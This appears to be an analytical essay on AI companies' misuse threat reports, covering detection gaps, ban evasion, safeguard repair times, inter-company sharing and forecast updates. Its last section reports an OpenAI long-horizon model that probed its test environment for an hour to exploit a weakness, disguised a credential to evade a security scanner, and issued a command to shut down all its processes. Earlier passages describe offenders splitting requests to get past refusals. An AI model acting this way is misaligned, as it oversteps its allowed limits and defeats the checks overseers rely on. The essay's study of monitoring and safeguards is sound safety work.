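Anthropic says that its September cases are not typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its report describes nine influence operations and one dating scam, but these counts don't show how common propaganda is relative to fraud, since the report may have left out many ordinary scams.

A systematic search gives a better idea of how common concerning research is than the five biological case studies, which are more alarming on their own. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses.

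A company can't describe the offenders it failed to notice, but it can use outside tips to estimate how many there are. Suppose outsiders report 50 abusive accounts and the company had already flagged 20 of them. If the 50 are a fair sample of all abusive accounts, the company's own systems catch about 40%. The sample may be skewed, because outsiders are more likely to notice an offender who posts in public than one who works in private. Still, a company could publish this figure without revealing how its detection works. Anthropic credits outside tips for at least two of its influence cases.

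A company also sees only the part of an operation on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that offenders may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas' conversations, another company's model to suggest short replies, and a third model for pictures. Anthropic learned about the other two models because it investigated the whole operation, which it would not have time to do for every suspicious account.

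A company's monitoring misses almost all misuse of open-weight models. If better safeguards drove half of a company's offenders to models they could run themselves, its reports would show a fall in misuse even if harm stayed the same. Anthropic has seen offenders prepare for such a move. The Malian platform runs on local models, and a Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences had connected it to a self-hosted model.

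Companies often learn of an operation after it has done harm. The Russian-linked espionage group had stolen more than 300,000 identity records from one North African agency by the time Anthropic stopped it. Influence operations are a partial exception, because an AI company may see people planning a campaign before a social network sees the posts. But once the campaign begins, the AI company needs outside research to learn whether anyone paid attention.

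### How long bans and repairs take

Attacks can be much faster than investigations. Some of the breaches in Anthropic's report took two to three hours. Yet one attacker spent about three weeks using a Claude credential stolen from a customer, and the lone activist ran a campaign for a month on stolen credentials.

Banned operators may soon return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected to a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to its models. The operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the operators quickly switched to other accounts. OpenAI tried to prevent this when it disrupted a large scam operation in Cambodia. It banned the existing accounts and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

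Bans also cannot undo what a model has already helped someone build. Anthropic stopped the Malian consultant from using Claude for further development, but the finished platform did not need Claude and remained in use.

Little public evidence shows how long companies take to repair a safeguard after they detect misuse. X took about two weeks to reduce the share of sexualised images from Grok, and Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Both companies were under intense public pressure, so ordinary repairs may well take longer. Anthropic's September report describes many improvements but does not give comparable repair times. For each case, a company could publish the dates of the first known misuse, its detection and the change to the safeguard. Forecasters could then estimate how much harm a new misuse would do before the safeguard was repaired.

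### Sharing information between companies

Offenders look for the service with the weakest safeguards. The developer of the life-science platform programmed it to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. When one company improves its safeguards, offenders can therefore move to its competitors, unless the competitors learn about the problem too.

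A case from Kenya shows that sharing information between AI companies can work. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. Anthropic investigated and found someone using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, each meant to look like a spontaneous comment from an ordinary Kenyan. Anthropic banned the account and developed ways to detect similar activity. As far as it could tell, the posts had not reached any real people.

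The companies say they shared information with competitors, app stores and governments in many other cases. They seldom say what the recipients did with it, so it is hard to judge how often sharing prevents harm. Sharing is least useful for open-weight models, since nobody can ban the person running one.

### Changing the next forecast

Anthropic's work on conventional weapons shows how a discovery can affect each part of a forecast. After its November 2025 report, Anthropic identified a new category of offender, people who use Claude to develop software for weapons. It has since introduced classifiers for work on weapons and powerful explosives. Its red team has also written tests of whether models can locate people from fragmentary information or design drones to hit a moving target. Models are steadily improving at these simulated tasks, so the next forecast can include measurements of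 a capability that the previous one may have left out.

The study of banned accounts led to similar changes in cybersecurity. Anthropic expanded its classifiers to cover techniques common among the highest-risk offenders and began developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions. It is also discussing with MITRE new catalogue entries that would help other companies describe the same behaviour in their threat profiles.

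A case can also show that a forecast focused on the wrong actor. Anthropic designed its biological classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but its September cases involved working scientists, some on state-supported projects. Two were redesigning toxins, and Anthropic had set the classifiers to allow most of this work because the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer a scientist's purpose from a technical conversation, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. It does not claim that the scientists meant harm, so the cases are better evidence of a gap in the safeguards than of misuse.

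Developers also learn from incidents what to test. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian offender, but its safeguards were less consistent when the offender split the work across smaller sessions. A test of single requests only would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and missed this inconsistency.

These changes mostly improve the list of possible misuses and the tests for them. To correct its estimates of how often each misuse will occur, a developer needs measured rates, like those OpenAI uses to check its deployment simulations. A threat report with a dozen striking cases can lead a developer to add a dozen threat profiles without helping it decide which deserves the most work.

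### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI went through a similar process with harmful actions that a model took on its own, rather than misuse. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how staff tried out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. They saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

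In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the task's instructions to submit them to a public website. Restrictions on its test environment should have prevented this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

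OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. The monitor addresses the weakness that GTG-1002 exposed in checks on single techniques.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, and reported no serious failures of the safeguards in that time.

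OpenAI also says that better results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging evidence for learning from incidents, but the replay tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had inspired them, so it could not show how they would handle new kinds.

This limitation is more serious for misuse. OpenAI could pause its model for a small group of employees, none of whom wanted the failures to continue. But offenders adapt to new safeguards, so tests based on last year's cases gradually become easier to pass without the product becoming safer.

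Detection systems based on past cases can also distort the record. Now that Anthropic is looking for autonomous attacks, it will probably find more of them next year even if they don't become more common, while other kinds of misuse may go unnoticed. Developers can reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of activity each year with the same method, and by continuing to check new features for harms that nobody has listed.
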